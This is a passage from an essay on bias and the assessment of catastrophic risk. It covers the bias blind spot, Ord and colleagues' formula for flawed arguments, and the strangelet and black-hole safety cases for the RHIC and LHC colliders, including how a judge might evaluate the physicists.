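*Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with 1,057 people in the United States and Canada, covering 18 biases. Participants read descriptions of several biases and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they and the average respondent showed each one. In the first experiment, they rated themselves 4.2 on average and the average respondent 4.7. These ratings can't both be accurate, because the average respondent's true level is the average of everyone's own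 levels. The gap appeared for every bias, including disconfirmation bias, for which people rated themselves 4.5 and the average respondent 4.8.

In both experiments, people who scored higher on a reasoning test had slightly larger blind spots (a correlation of 0.20). This would be harmless if they really were less biased, as the cognitive sophistication hypothesis claims. Mandel and colleagues tested the hypothesis in the second experiment with six tasks that elicit biases. The better reasoners showed less bias on three of the tasks, but that didn't account for their larger blind spots. For five of the six biases, the size of a person's blind spot was also unrelated to how biased they were on the task. Mandel and colleagues therefore rejected the hypothesis.

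Pronin argues that people have a bias blind spot because they look for bias in themselves by introspection, which seldom reveals it, but judge others by how people generally behave. Mandel and colleagues found only weak support for this. Their participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection, whether judging themselves or others, and differences in how much people used introspection explained only about 1% of the variation in blind spots.

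The best-supported explanation makes the blind spot look less like an error. Experimenters tell participants that people in general show a certain bias, then ask how strongly the average respondent shows it. Participants may repeat that description when they rate others, but it gives them much less information about themselves. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the midpoint, while 50% gave themselves one. In Pronin's original study, people rated one of their parents as no more biased than themselves on nearly every item, though they rated the average American as more biased than either. So people may exaggerate strangers' biases as well as overlook their own.

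Anyone who learns about biases from a book is in much the same position as these participants. Yudkowsky's chapter describes how people in general go wrong, and readers who then see a stranger's risk estimate can readily apply that description to the stranger. It applies to the readers too, but they accept this less easily because they know so much about themselves.

### When each side thinks the other is biased

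In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses "debunking" to mean rejecting what someone says by attributing a bias to them. He asks how often people can rationally keep their beliefs by debunking those who disagree. The critic needs grounds for thinking that the virologist is more biased than he is, not just that she is biased. If they are equally biased, he has no more reason to discount her 10% than his own 1%. Ballantyne doubts that people have such grounds as often as they suppose, because they judge their own biases so poorly.

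Mandel and colleagues' results weaken that argument a little, because they suggest that part of the blind spot comes from how experimenters ask the question. But they give the critic no reason to trust himself more. He would have one if he had made his estimate before the laboratory leak and she had made hers after it, since other people could check the dates. His impression that he is calm wouldn't help, because she probably has the same impression of herself.

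Thomas Kelly, in *Bias: A Philosophical Study* (2022), argues that taking a side on a disputed question often commits people to regarding their opponents as biased. Suppose the critic is sure that the risk is about 1% and finds that the virologist and nine of her colleagues all put it near 10%. By his standard, all ten are wrong in the same direction, which looks like bias rather than random error. He can draw this conclusion without knowing anything about their psychology. The virologists can reason the same way about him and the people who agree with him.

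Kelly's point makes such accusations more understandable, because the critic can make them without being vain or dishonest. It also limits their use, because the critic inferred the virologists' bias from his belief that the risk is 1%, so using that bias to support the belief would be circular. He would need evidence of bias that someone with no opinion about the risk could accept, such as a record of the same virologists overestimating smaller outbreaks.

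Accusations of bias also change how people behave towards each other. In *When Disagreement Gets Ugly*, Kathleen Kennedy and Emily Pronin (2008) found that people see those who disagree with them as biased, which helps to explain why they choose aggressive responses over cooperative ones. People who were led to see an opponent as biased chose more aggressive responses, which made them look more biased to others. Kennedy and Pronin describe this as a spiral. In a dispute about a catastrophe, a virologist might stop showing her calculations to critics who called her hysterical, and they would then be less likely to find a real mistake in them.

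### Whether people can be even-handed

Yudkowsky still thinks ignorance of biases is worse than knowing about them, and that people should scrutinize welcome and unwelcome arguments equally. Since the incident with the man who sighed, he has tried never to mention overconfidence without first explaining disconfirmation bias, and he spent thirty minutes of one talk on that warning.

Warning people about a bias may not reduce it. Taber and Lodge repeatedly told their students to be fair, but the students who cared most about the issues were still biased. Telling people to ignore an anchor has also had little or no effect in psychologists' experiments. People may also form an opinion before they begin to weigh the arguments. Yudkowsky cites a study in which Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky asked 24 colleagues who were choosing between two job offers how likely they were to take each one. On average,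 they gave the likelier offer a 66% chance, but 23 of the 24 took it. Someone who thinks he is still weighing a risk report may likewise have already made up his mind.

Better evidence supports making people consider another interpretation. In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman used a task like Kahan's, but made people consider competing readings of the numbers before they answered. Highly numerate people were then more likely than others to choose the correct reading when it contradicted their beliefs, though this is only one study. Training has also improved some people's forecasts, but a person can become more accurate on average without becoming fair to opponents.

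The man with twenty reports could use a similar procedure. If he has time to examine only ten, he can pick five at random from each side. On average he will reject two from each, leaving eight reports on each side. He has to search both sides equally hard, but he doesn't have to reject equal numbers. If bias had ruined six of the alarming reports and two of the reassuring ones, a fair search of all twenty would leave four alarming reports and eight reassuring ones, and he would be right to feel reassured. If he doubts that he can search both sides equally hard, he can give the reassuring reports to someone who expects the technology to be dangerous.

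## The chance that a technical analysis is itself wrong

A reader who checks alarming and reassuring reports equally hard will still miss some mistakes in both. Ord and colleagues worked out how much the missed mistakes should change the reader's estimate. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the probability only if the report's argument is sound. Out of a billion arguments that look sound, many will have a hidden flaw, so the reader shouldn't simply adopt the report's figure.

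Write X for the catastrophe, A for the argument being sound and ¬A for its being unsound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

The report supplies only P(X|A). The reader has to judge the flaw probability, P(¬A), and how likely the catastrophe would be if the argument were flawed, P(X|¬A). Ord and colleagues set both at one in a thousand in their example:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

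The answer is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so it would hardly change if the report had called the catastrophe impossible and the first term were zero.

Ord and colleagues use retractions to judge how often arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Serious flaws are probably more common, since a journal retracts a paper only after somebody notices the problem. But error rates may be lower in physics, and a safety report on a famous experiment probably gets more scrutiny than most papers.

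Retractions don't help us estimate P(X|¬A), which matters just as much. A flaw in a safety argument leaves readers with roughly the estimate they would have made without the report, because the flaw isn't itself evidence of danger. If that estimate is one in ten million, the formula gives about 1.1 in a billion, hardly more than the report's own figure. The thousandfold increase is right only if that estimate is one in a thousand.

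### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculation. To find the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might use Newton's theory of gravity. Her model would include the positions, speeds and masses of the asteroid and the Earth, and she would have to decide whether to add other planets. She would then calculate the asteroid's path. The theory only has to be accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's is for most asteroids but not for electrons in an atom.

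The argument is sound only if all three parts are adequate. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation, then

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If the probabilities are 99.9%, 99% and 98%, for example, P(A) is about 96.9%, so the probability of a flaw is about 3.1%. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic could remove less than two thirds of that 3.1%.

Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. For nine years, a widely used search routine in Java had a bug that appeared only with very long lists. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts are probably more careful, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a rate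 of one mistake per thousand simple calculations.

Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he based on how fast it was losing heat. They blame the error on radioactivity, a heat source unknown at the time. But England, Molnar and Richter (2007), in *John Perry's neglected critique of Kelvin's age for the Earth*, showed that this popular explanation is wrong, because adding radioactivity to Kelvin's calculation doesn't correct it. According to American Scientist's *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth*, one of Kelvin's assistants, John Perry, found the real problem. Kelvin had assumed that the Earth's interior was rigid, whereas Perry thought that heat might move through it more easily, for example by convection. Perry's version, published in 1895, gave an age of two or three billion years, according to John Lienhard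 of the University of Houston. The accepted age is now about 4.5 billion. Physicists already understood convection, so Kelvin's mistake looks more like a failed model than a failed theory.

Ord and colleagues' example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which far exceeded its predicted yield. Its fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and a Japanese fisherman died. Ord and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, that the designers overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say this is false. Modern calculations at Los Alamos show that lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and colleagues at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, got similar results with their own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error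 in how the designers modelled materials, but think the real reason may never be fully understood.

Whatever the reasons, both predictions were wrong, Kelvin's by a factor of more than 100 and the bomb designers' by about two. Ord and colleagues chose these cases because they were failures, so the cases can't show how often such analyses fail. The flaw in an analysis can also be hard to find. Seventy years after Castle Bravo, specialists who knew that the prediction was wrong still couldn't explain why.

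### The heavy-ion collider

Ord and colleagues also discuss the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle of "strange" matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the Earth. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the controversy to a physicist who was trying to calm fears about black holes.

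Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, used astronomy to limit the risk. High-energy particles from space, called cosmic rays, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. But a strangelet made that way would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up, while one made in the collider might be almost at rest. They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. If these collisions made slow strangelets, some would end up in the gas that forms stars, and would later destroy those stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues assumed that strangelets could cause at most half as many again without anyone noticing, which put the chance of a dangerous strangelet below one in 10¹⁹ per collision.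 The collider would make about 20 billion collisions a year, so

(2 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁻¹⁹ = 2 × 10⁻⁹

or two in a billion per year. This is an upper bound, and the true risk could be zero. Dar and colleagues concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that this doesn't follow. If the true risk were at the bound, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%.

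Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of a flaw would be about 0.3%, far above two in a billion. The chance of a catastrophe would be smaller than 0.3%. If a flaw left a one in a thousand chance of disaster each year, the annual risk would be about three in a million, and it could be much lower. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's safety review, lists several other conditions for a disaster. For example, strangelets would have to be stable enough at a very small size, and theory suggests that heavy-ion collisions are a poor way to make them. Kent warns that these theoretical reasons aren't independent of the astronomical ones, since the astronomical bounds also rely on assumptions about how strangelets behave. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent,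 2000), he notes that the Brookhaven reviewers came to accept that strangelets with certain unfortunate properties would invalidate all the astronomical bounds.

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) described a gap in the collider's safety case after the collider had been running for five years. Because of the anthropic shadow, the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such catastrophes are rare. Ord and colleagues call this gap a flaw in an argument pivotal to the collider's safety assessment. However, Tegmark and Bostrom say that other planets and old stars still provide evidence, since people could have seen them disappear. The supernova argument relies on distant stars, so the gap hardly affects it. The gap matters mainly for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and kill observers before they could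 see it.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to close the gap by using the Earth's age. They argued that if catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed before the Earth. They calculated that natural catastrophes of this kind happen at most about once in a billion years. Assuming that natural events are at least 1,000 times as likely as accelerators to cause one, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

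Kent replied in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that their argument contained a "fundamental error". If a catastrophe can destroy a planet only after the planet forms, early and late planets have the same chance of reaching a given age, so the risk can't be inferred from the Earth's late formation. This seems right for strangelets but is less convincing for vacuum decay, which could destroy a region of space before any planets had formed there. Kent also objected that the factor of 1,000 could be as low as 10 on cautious assumptions, which would weaken the bound to one in ten billion. His own published critique of the safety case mistakenly doubled one of Brookhaven's bounds, an error he corrected only in 2015, after a reader queried the figure.

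### How evidence of bias changes the estimate

A critic who can't find a flaw may still have evidence that one is likely. In the earlier example, the flaw probability was one in a thousand, or odds of 1 to 999. Suppose that signs of wishful modelling appear three times as often in flawed reports as in sound ones. If the critic finds these signs, the odds become 3 to 999, and the flaw probability rises to about 0.3%. The formula then gives

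P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + (0.003 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000003

The answer roughly triples, to three in a million, without anyone having found an error in the report.

There is some evidence that people's expectations cause errors even in physics. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, describes how Nichols and Hull measured the pressure of light and found that it agreed with theory to within 1%. Later researchers found that Nichols and Hull had made mistakes with units and logarithms, and that the true disagreement was 10%. Jeng suggests that the pair would have checked their calculations more carefully if the mistakes had spoiled the agreement. In another case, a group led by Fairbank measured electric charges that closely matched the predicted charges of quarks. The group then repeated the analysis after adding a random number to the data, and didn't look at the number until they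 had finished calculating. The new results fitted no major theory.

Uneven checking can also raise P(X|¬A). Suppose an analyst who hopes a technology is safe makes 100 mistakes that exaggerate the danger and 100 that hide it. If he catches 80 of the first kind but only 40 of the second, three quarters of the remaining mistakes will hide danger. If this doubled P(X|¬A) in the example, the answer would rise again, to about six in a million.

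The critic needs a reason to choose a likelihood ratio of three rather than 1.1 or 30. Jeng's cases don't supply one, because Jeng picked them for the part bias had played in them. But people can reduce the bias without knowing the ratio. One way is to hide the result during the analysis, as Fairbank's group did. Ord and colleagues recommend that an institution appoint one team to assess the risk objectively and another to argue that the danger is real, with several rounds of mutual criticism.

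### Why doubt affects large and small estimates differently

Bias can also raise the flaw probability of an alarming report, but this has a much smaller effect. Ord and colleagues note that a possible flaw matters little when the estimate is moderately high. They don't work out how sure of a flaw a critic would have to be to lower such an estimate, but their formula gives the answer. The second term can't be negative, so

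P(X) ≥ P(X|A) P(A)

A critic who wants to divide the report's estimate by k needs P(X) to be no more than P(X|A)/k. This is possible only if

P(A) ≤ 1/k

To cut a risk estimate from 10% to 1% because the argument behind it may be flawed, someone must be at least 90% sure that it is flawed. Even 90% is enough only if the catastrophe could not happen if the argument were flawed.

Suppose that a report's estimate is 10% if its argument is sound, that there is a 30% chance of a flaw, and that the risk is 2% if there is one:

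P(X) = (0.7 × 10%) + (0.3 × 2%) = 7.6%

The table compares this report with the one that gave odds of one in a billion, in a case where the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed.

| Chance of a flaw | A 10% estimate becomes | A one-in-a-billion estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99% | 1 in a million |
| 1% | 9.9% | 10 in a million |
| 30% | 7.6% | 300 in a million |
| 90% | 2.8% | 900 in a million |

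Signs of bias with a likelihood ratio of three would raise the flaw probability from 30% to about 56% and lower the alarming estimate from 7.6% to 5.5%. The same evidence tripled the tiny estimate. Doubt about the report could also raise the alarming estimate, because the report may have left out something dangerous. If the risk given a flaw were 15%, and the flaw probability were still 30%, the estimate would be 11.5%.

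The difference depends on the size of the number, not on whether the report is alarming. If a report gave a 99.99% chance of doom, allowing for a 1% chance that its analysis was flawed, and a 50% risk of doom if it was, would lower the estimate only to about 99.5%. But the chance of survival would rise about fiftyfold, from 0.01% to about 0.5%.

A sceptic can reply that many alarming arguments are long and speculative, so P(A) may be low. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely to be right, the argument has only about an 11% chance of being sound. If the catastrophe had a 0.1% chance when the argument failed, the report's 10% would fall to about 1.2%. This is a good reply if the author gave her 10% assuming that every step was right. If she had already allowed for the chance that each step might fail, the sceptic would be counting the same doubt twice. The catastrophe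 might also happen in a way that doesn't need all ten steps, so 0.1% could be too low. Reassuring arguments can also be long, such as the collider argument, which has 30 steps.

### Whether the method proves too much

Ord and colleagues argue that a tiny chance of error can make an experiment unacceptable without ruling out everyday acts such as dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a way in which a falling pencil could destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than holding on to it, and the two risks cancel out. The same argument is harder to make for the collider, because physicists had described a specific way in which it might cause a disaster. A supporter who replied that its discoveries might one day save humanity would need to be equally specific about how.

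*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on risk assessment that compares artificial intelligence with the *Challenger* space shuttle, accepts that the objection is reasonable and says that any practical answer must rely partly on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. Kent adds that caution doesn't have to stop research. Brookhaven could have done more theoretical work and some preliminary experiments before running the collider at full power.

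A second safety argument can also reduce the risk from flaws. If two independent arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If the chance of disaster when both fail is one in a thousand, the total risk in the original example drops to about two in a billion. But the arguments have to be independent, and scientists influence each other. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of the uncertainties that scientists report, found that physics measurements published around the same time were more likely to agree.

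The method also applies to the paper that proposed it. Ord and colleagues accept this and suppose that there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reports at face value:

(0.9 × 0.000000001) + (0.1 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.0000001

This is one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure. Their paper contains mistakes, including in its explanations of Kelvin's error and Castle Bravo, but the formula doesn't depend on them.

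The objection that nobody knows the numbers is harder to answer. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, criticises people who give implausible claims a significant probability without substantial new evidence. The one in a thousand that Ord and colleagues use for P(X|¬A) is open to this criticism, and most of their result depends on that figure. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that risk managers often have only imprecise, disputed probabilities from experts and still have to choose. That is true, but it doesn't justify any particular number.

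The formula is more useful for finding out what someone would have to believe to accept a risk. Ord and colleagues apply it in this way to the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create a dangerous black hole. If a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people and society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then

P(X|¬A) P(¬A) ≤ 1,000 / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 0.00000015

Even if only one such safety argument in 10,000 were flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to keep expected deaths under 1,000. Ord and colleagues say that nobody should assume such a low figure without a substantial argument. The limit of 1,000 deaths is also generous. Kent guesses that most people would accept no more than about ten certain deaths from the Brookhaven collider, and a limit of ten would lower the 0.15% threshold to 0.0015%.

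*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a much higher flaw probability for the Large Hadron Collider's safety assessment, between one in 100 and one in 10, and treats this as roughly the ceiling on the total risk. The true risk would be that high only if every flaw led to disaster. A physicist who put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a billion could accept even a one in 10 chance of a flaw, because the expected number of deaths would be less than one. For someone who put the chance of disaster given a flaw at one in a thousand, the expected number would be 650,000. Even if the two agreed on how often safety reports are wrong, they would need knowledge of physics to settle how likely a disaster is when a report is wrong.

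## Judging experts whose work one cannot check: the collider cases

Most people who might have to stop a dangerous experiment don't know enough to check the experts' work. In 2008 two plaintiffs asked Helen Gillmor, a federal judge in Hawaii, to halt the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, because they feared it could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. She dismissed the case because the American government's part in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". A Swiss court dismissed another case because CERN, the European laboratory that runs the collider, has immunity there, so neither court considered whether the collider was safe.

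A judge who did consider it would have had to assess calculations that few people outside particle physics can follow. The law professor Eric Johnson, who recounts the dispute in *The Black Hole Case*, thinks she could have learned a lot by examining the people who did them.

### How the safety argument changed

In 1999 the physicists who reviewed Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider said that no collider in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole. Their calculation was rough, but the shortfall was so large that they saw no point in refining it. Francesco Calogero, a physicist who had criticised the handling of the strangelet risk, agreed that simple calculations ruled out black holes.

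They had all assumed that space has three dimensions. In 2001 two teams showed that if there are extra dimensions, gravity could be much stronger at very short distances. Steven Giddings, a member of one team, suggested that the Large Hadron Collider might then make a black hole every second.

A new CERN safety study in 2003 accepted that the collider would make black holes if the new theory was right, but said that they would evaporate almost at once. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that black holes give off radiation and lose mass, and that the smallest ones do so fastest. Nobody has observed this radiation. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped to establish the theory of this radiation, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". After critics of the collider cited this, Unruh told the *New York Times* that they had missed his point,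 and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate.

Giddings then worked with Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, on an argument that would hold even if Hawking was wrong. They finished it in 2008, shortly before the collider was due to start.

Johnson sees a pattern of physicists giving confident assurances and quietly abandoning them when somebody finds a weakness. That description fits the 1999 assurance but is less fair to the later change, because CERN never gave up the evaporation argument. In CERN's second safety study, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) still expected black holes to evaporate and added further arguments in case they didn't.

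The 1999 mistake is also poor evidence of bias. Calogero made it too, and he was not trying to protect colliders from criticism. A particle physicist later helped to expose it, although this took little courage because the prospect of making black holes also made the new collider more exciting.

### What the physicists argued in 2008

The physicists again looked to cosmic rays for evidence. A cosmic-ray proton needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match the collider's design energy when it strikes a proton in the atmosphere. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cosmic rays with at least this energy reach each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has a surface of 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so the total is

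(5 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (5 × 10¹⁸) × (1.4 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

About 10¹⁷ collisions would occur in each of the collider's two largest detectors over its lifetime. Ellis and colleagues conclude that the equivalent of the whole experiment has already occurred naturally about a hundred thousand times on Earth alone.

As with strangelets, the difficulty is that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, addressed this by supposing that one reassurance after another had failed.

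The first safety argument was that any black hole the collider produced would evaporate. Hawking's calculation supports this, and quantum physics offers a more general reason to expect it. A black hole made from ordinary particles has no property that would prevent it from turning back into ordinary particles, and it should do so in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

If black holes were stable, many would start with an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them were charged. Matter slows charged objects, so the Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays made. Both have survived, so a dangerous black hole would have to lose its charge without evaporating. Losing charge and evaporating depend on similar quantum principles, and nobody has a concrete theory in which only one of them happens.

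Giddings and Mangano supposed that a stable, neutral black hole ends up inside the Earth anyway. How fast it would grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its familiar form to the stronger one. If this distance is less than about 200 angstroms (20 billionths of a metre), the solar system will end before the black hole has grown much. If it is greater, the black hole could grow faster. Johnson reports that, with one extra dimension, they found it would take at least 300,000 years to destroy the Earth.

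For these faster cases, Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, and a black hole trapped inside one would destroy the star long before it reached the ages astronomers observe. The survival of such stars rules out dangerous black holes if the distance is more than about 15 angstroms. Both arguments cover the range from 15 to 200 angstroms, so each has some room for error. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, which makes it harder to show that the collider is safe.

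Part of the argument relies on only a few stars. Strong magnetic fields can reduce the energy of cosmic rays before they reach a star, so only stars with suitable fields, masses and ages count as evidence. Johnson says that Giddings and Mangano found eight such white dwarfs, and that the data for five of them came from a single paper. Mangano later said that if dangerous black holes were possible, the chance that even one such star would have survived was less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The probability of a disaster depends far more on the chance that the argument contains a mistake than on this figure.

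In August 2008 Rainer Plaga, an astrophysicist employed by the German government, proposed a different model, in which a black hole could grow quickly and release as much energy as 12 megatons of TNT every second. He also argued that black holes smaller than those Giddings and Mangano had considered might pass through white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano answered the first objection within 19 days, saying that he had applied a formula inconsistently. According to Johnson, they didn't answer the second. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, whose model Plaga had used, then argued in a paper with a colleague that the collider was not dangerous.

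### Examining the physicists instead

Johnson sets out his alternative in *The Black Hole Case* and in a later chapter, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*. A judge would look at the reviewers' careers, their group's norms, the complexity of their argument, and how much discretion it gave them. She might struggle to find a neutral expert to take the inquiry further, because about half of the world's particle physicists use CERN for their research.

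The reviewers had a stake in the outcome. Mangano belonged to the review group that relied on his own paper, and Giddings had an approved visiting position at CERN. Johnson counts all five members of the group as CERN physicists, though the published review lists Igor Tkachev at a Russian institute. Johnson says the scandal would be enormous if a drug company relied on a safety panel like this.

Johnson also thinks a physicist who publicly expressed doubts could lose the respect of colleagues. John Ellis, a CERN theorist and one of the reviewers, called the critics "nuts" and suggested that one of them was suing for money, although the man had asked for an injunction and no damages. CERN's chief scientist told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to say the probability of disaster was zero, rather than very small. The claims also grew stronger at each level of the organisation.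 Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance", the review group "no conceivable danger", and CERN's policy committee called the group's work "proof". A judge has good reason to distrust such summaries and read the original paper. But the exaggeration came after Giddings and Mangano had finished their calculations, so it is weak evidence that they calculated badly.

Johnson observes that no amount of bias would make someone believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but a long, complex argument offers many more chances to choose convenient assumptions or data. This is sensible, but the simple arguments about black holes did worse than the complex one. The 1999 assurance was simple and wrong. 4gravitons' *LHC Black Hole Reassurance* (2024), a physics blog post, describes a calculation in which a black hole swallows only what falls directly into it, and so wouldn't double in size before the stars burned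 out. The blogger later decided that this calculation was too simple. Giddings and Mangano allowed for the matter that a growing black hole would draw in from much further away, which made their paper harder to check but more realistic.

The physicists who assessed the collider say that they used their discretion to assume the worst wherever they were uncertain, so that discretion matters less than it might seem. A judge could ask another physicist whether each assumption really was unfavourable to the collider, which is easier than redoing the whole analysis.

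Johnson's most striking evidence is Ellis's 2010 remark to *Physics World* that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion". To Johnson, this appears to confirm that the researchers were working towards a result. But Ellis also said that the answer to each new speculation came back to the cosmic-ray argument, and that the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that its arguments were valid. A physicist might say this because he already had a sound argument or because he simply wanted the collider to run. The remark is better evidence of how hard Ellis would have looked for a gap. The simple cosmic-ray argument did have a gap, for fast neutral black holes, and his colleague Mangano spent months trying to close it.

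Johnson also suggests comparing what scientists say about their own experiments with what they say about other risks. The physicist Lisa Randall is confident that the collider is safe, yet she writes that before the financial crisis, financial experts were short-sighted and had conflicts of interest. A judge could fairly ask her why physicists are different. Randall would need to answer with physics, perhaps by pointing out that physicists can test their models against billion-year-old white dwarfs, while bankers had no comparable evidence.

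### Why interested authors can still be right

If a white dwarf is as old as astronomers think, and the calculation of what a black hole would do to it is correct, the conclusion follows regardless of who employs Mangano or what he hoped to find. This is another case of screening off, and it is the physicists' best reply to Johnson. A judge who can't assess the calculation can't use that reply herself, but she can look for people who can assess it.

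The astronomers who measured the stars are also unlikely to have been biased in the collider's favour. They didn't know that anyone would use their results to judge the safety of the planet, so they had no reason to shade them towards safety. Johnson worries that they also took less care because they didn't know this, which is possible.

Defenders of the collider add that physicists love their children too. Johnson replies that nobody accuses the physicists of trying to destroy the Earth, but he suspects they would accept a higher risk for their experiment than other people would. This seems right, and it is a reason for someone else to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the physicists miscalculated the risk.

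### How a novice can choose between experts

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when experts disagree: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their qualifications, their interests and biases, and their track records. Johnson's evidence about careers falls under interests and biases.

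A novice who can't follow an argument can still notice whether one side answers the other's objections. Giddings and Mangano did not answer Plaga's second point, which counts slightly against them, though experts also ignore objections they find weak. A court could order the pair to reply.

Many physicists agreed that the collider was safe. A committee of the American Physical Society endorsed CERN's review, as did Britain's Institute of Physics. Peskin (2008), in *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?*, a commentary on Giddings and Mangano's paper, said that their arguments constrained the possibility of dangerous black holes. But Goldman warns that further experts add little evidence if they would have agreed with the first one whatever he said. Suppose that an expert who checks an argument is three times as likely to endorse it if it is sound as if it is flawed. If ten experts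 check it independently and all endorse it, the likelihood ratio is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. If nine of them just trust the first, the ratio is only 3. A judge should therefore ask which endorsers did their own calculations. Goldman also notes that a bias shared by a whole field makes agreement within it hard to interpret, which is Johnson's concern about particle physics.

Track records help most when a novice can check the result, as with an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse. Particle physicists have made many successful predictions, including the Higgs boson, which the collider found. But in 1999 they were wrong about whether colliders can make black holes. Nobody can build a track record of predicting the end of the world.

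Yudkowsky doubts that a scholar of biases who can't read the equations could check the physicists' work. He writes that a committee on a possible physics disaster must include physicists, along with somebody who knows the danger of having an answer before finishing the question. That person should remember that Enrico Fermi said "Nuts!" to Leo Szilard's idea that a nuclear chain reaction could be used for weapons. Someone who noticed Fermi's haste would have had a good reason to ask for an experiment, but only the experiment could show how many neutrons uranium releases.

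Johnson's own article supports this doubt. He says that CERN's policy committee was wrong to cite the Sun, because Giddings and Mangano never used it to exclude a risk. They did, for charged black holes. Johnson was right that the committee had exaggerated, but a physicist would probably have caught his mistake.

### What running the collider has shown

In August 2008 Ellis told colleagues that the best answer to the critics was to get the collider working, and that within weeks everyone would know the review was right. Johnson points out that this doesn't follow, because a black hole could grow inside the Earth for a long time before anybody noticed.

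The collider began colliding protons in late 2009. It reached 8 trillion electronvolts in its first run and 13 trillion in 2015, just under its design energy of 14 trillion. The uneventful years since then are evidence against predictions of a quick disaster, such as the calculation by Otto Rössler, a pioneer of chaos theory, that the world might end slightly more than five years after the first collisions at full energy. But if a black hole needs at least 300,000 years to destroy the Earth, the first 17 years are less than 0.01% of that time, and we would expect them to be uneventful.

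Physicists have also searched the collider's data for the spray of particles that an evaporating black hole would produce, and haven't found it. This makes it less likely that the collider produces black holes at all, but it is weaker evidence against stable ones, which wouldn't produce that spray.

The collider's builders did make ordinary mistakes. In 2007 one of its magnet units exploded during a test because the designers at Fermilab, an American laboratory, had overlooked what its director called "some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews missed the mistake. The next year, a faulty electrical connection damaged 53 magnet units. Neither accident is much evidence about white dwarfs, but a judge should remember those four reviews when told that several experts have reviewed an argument.

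### How readily a warning should earn a hearing

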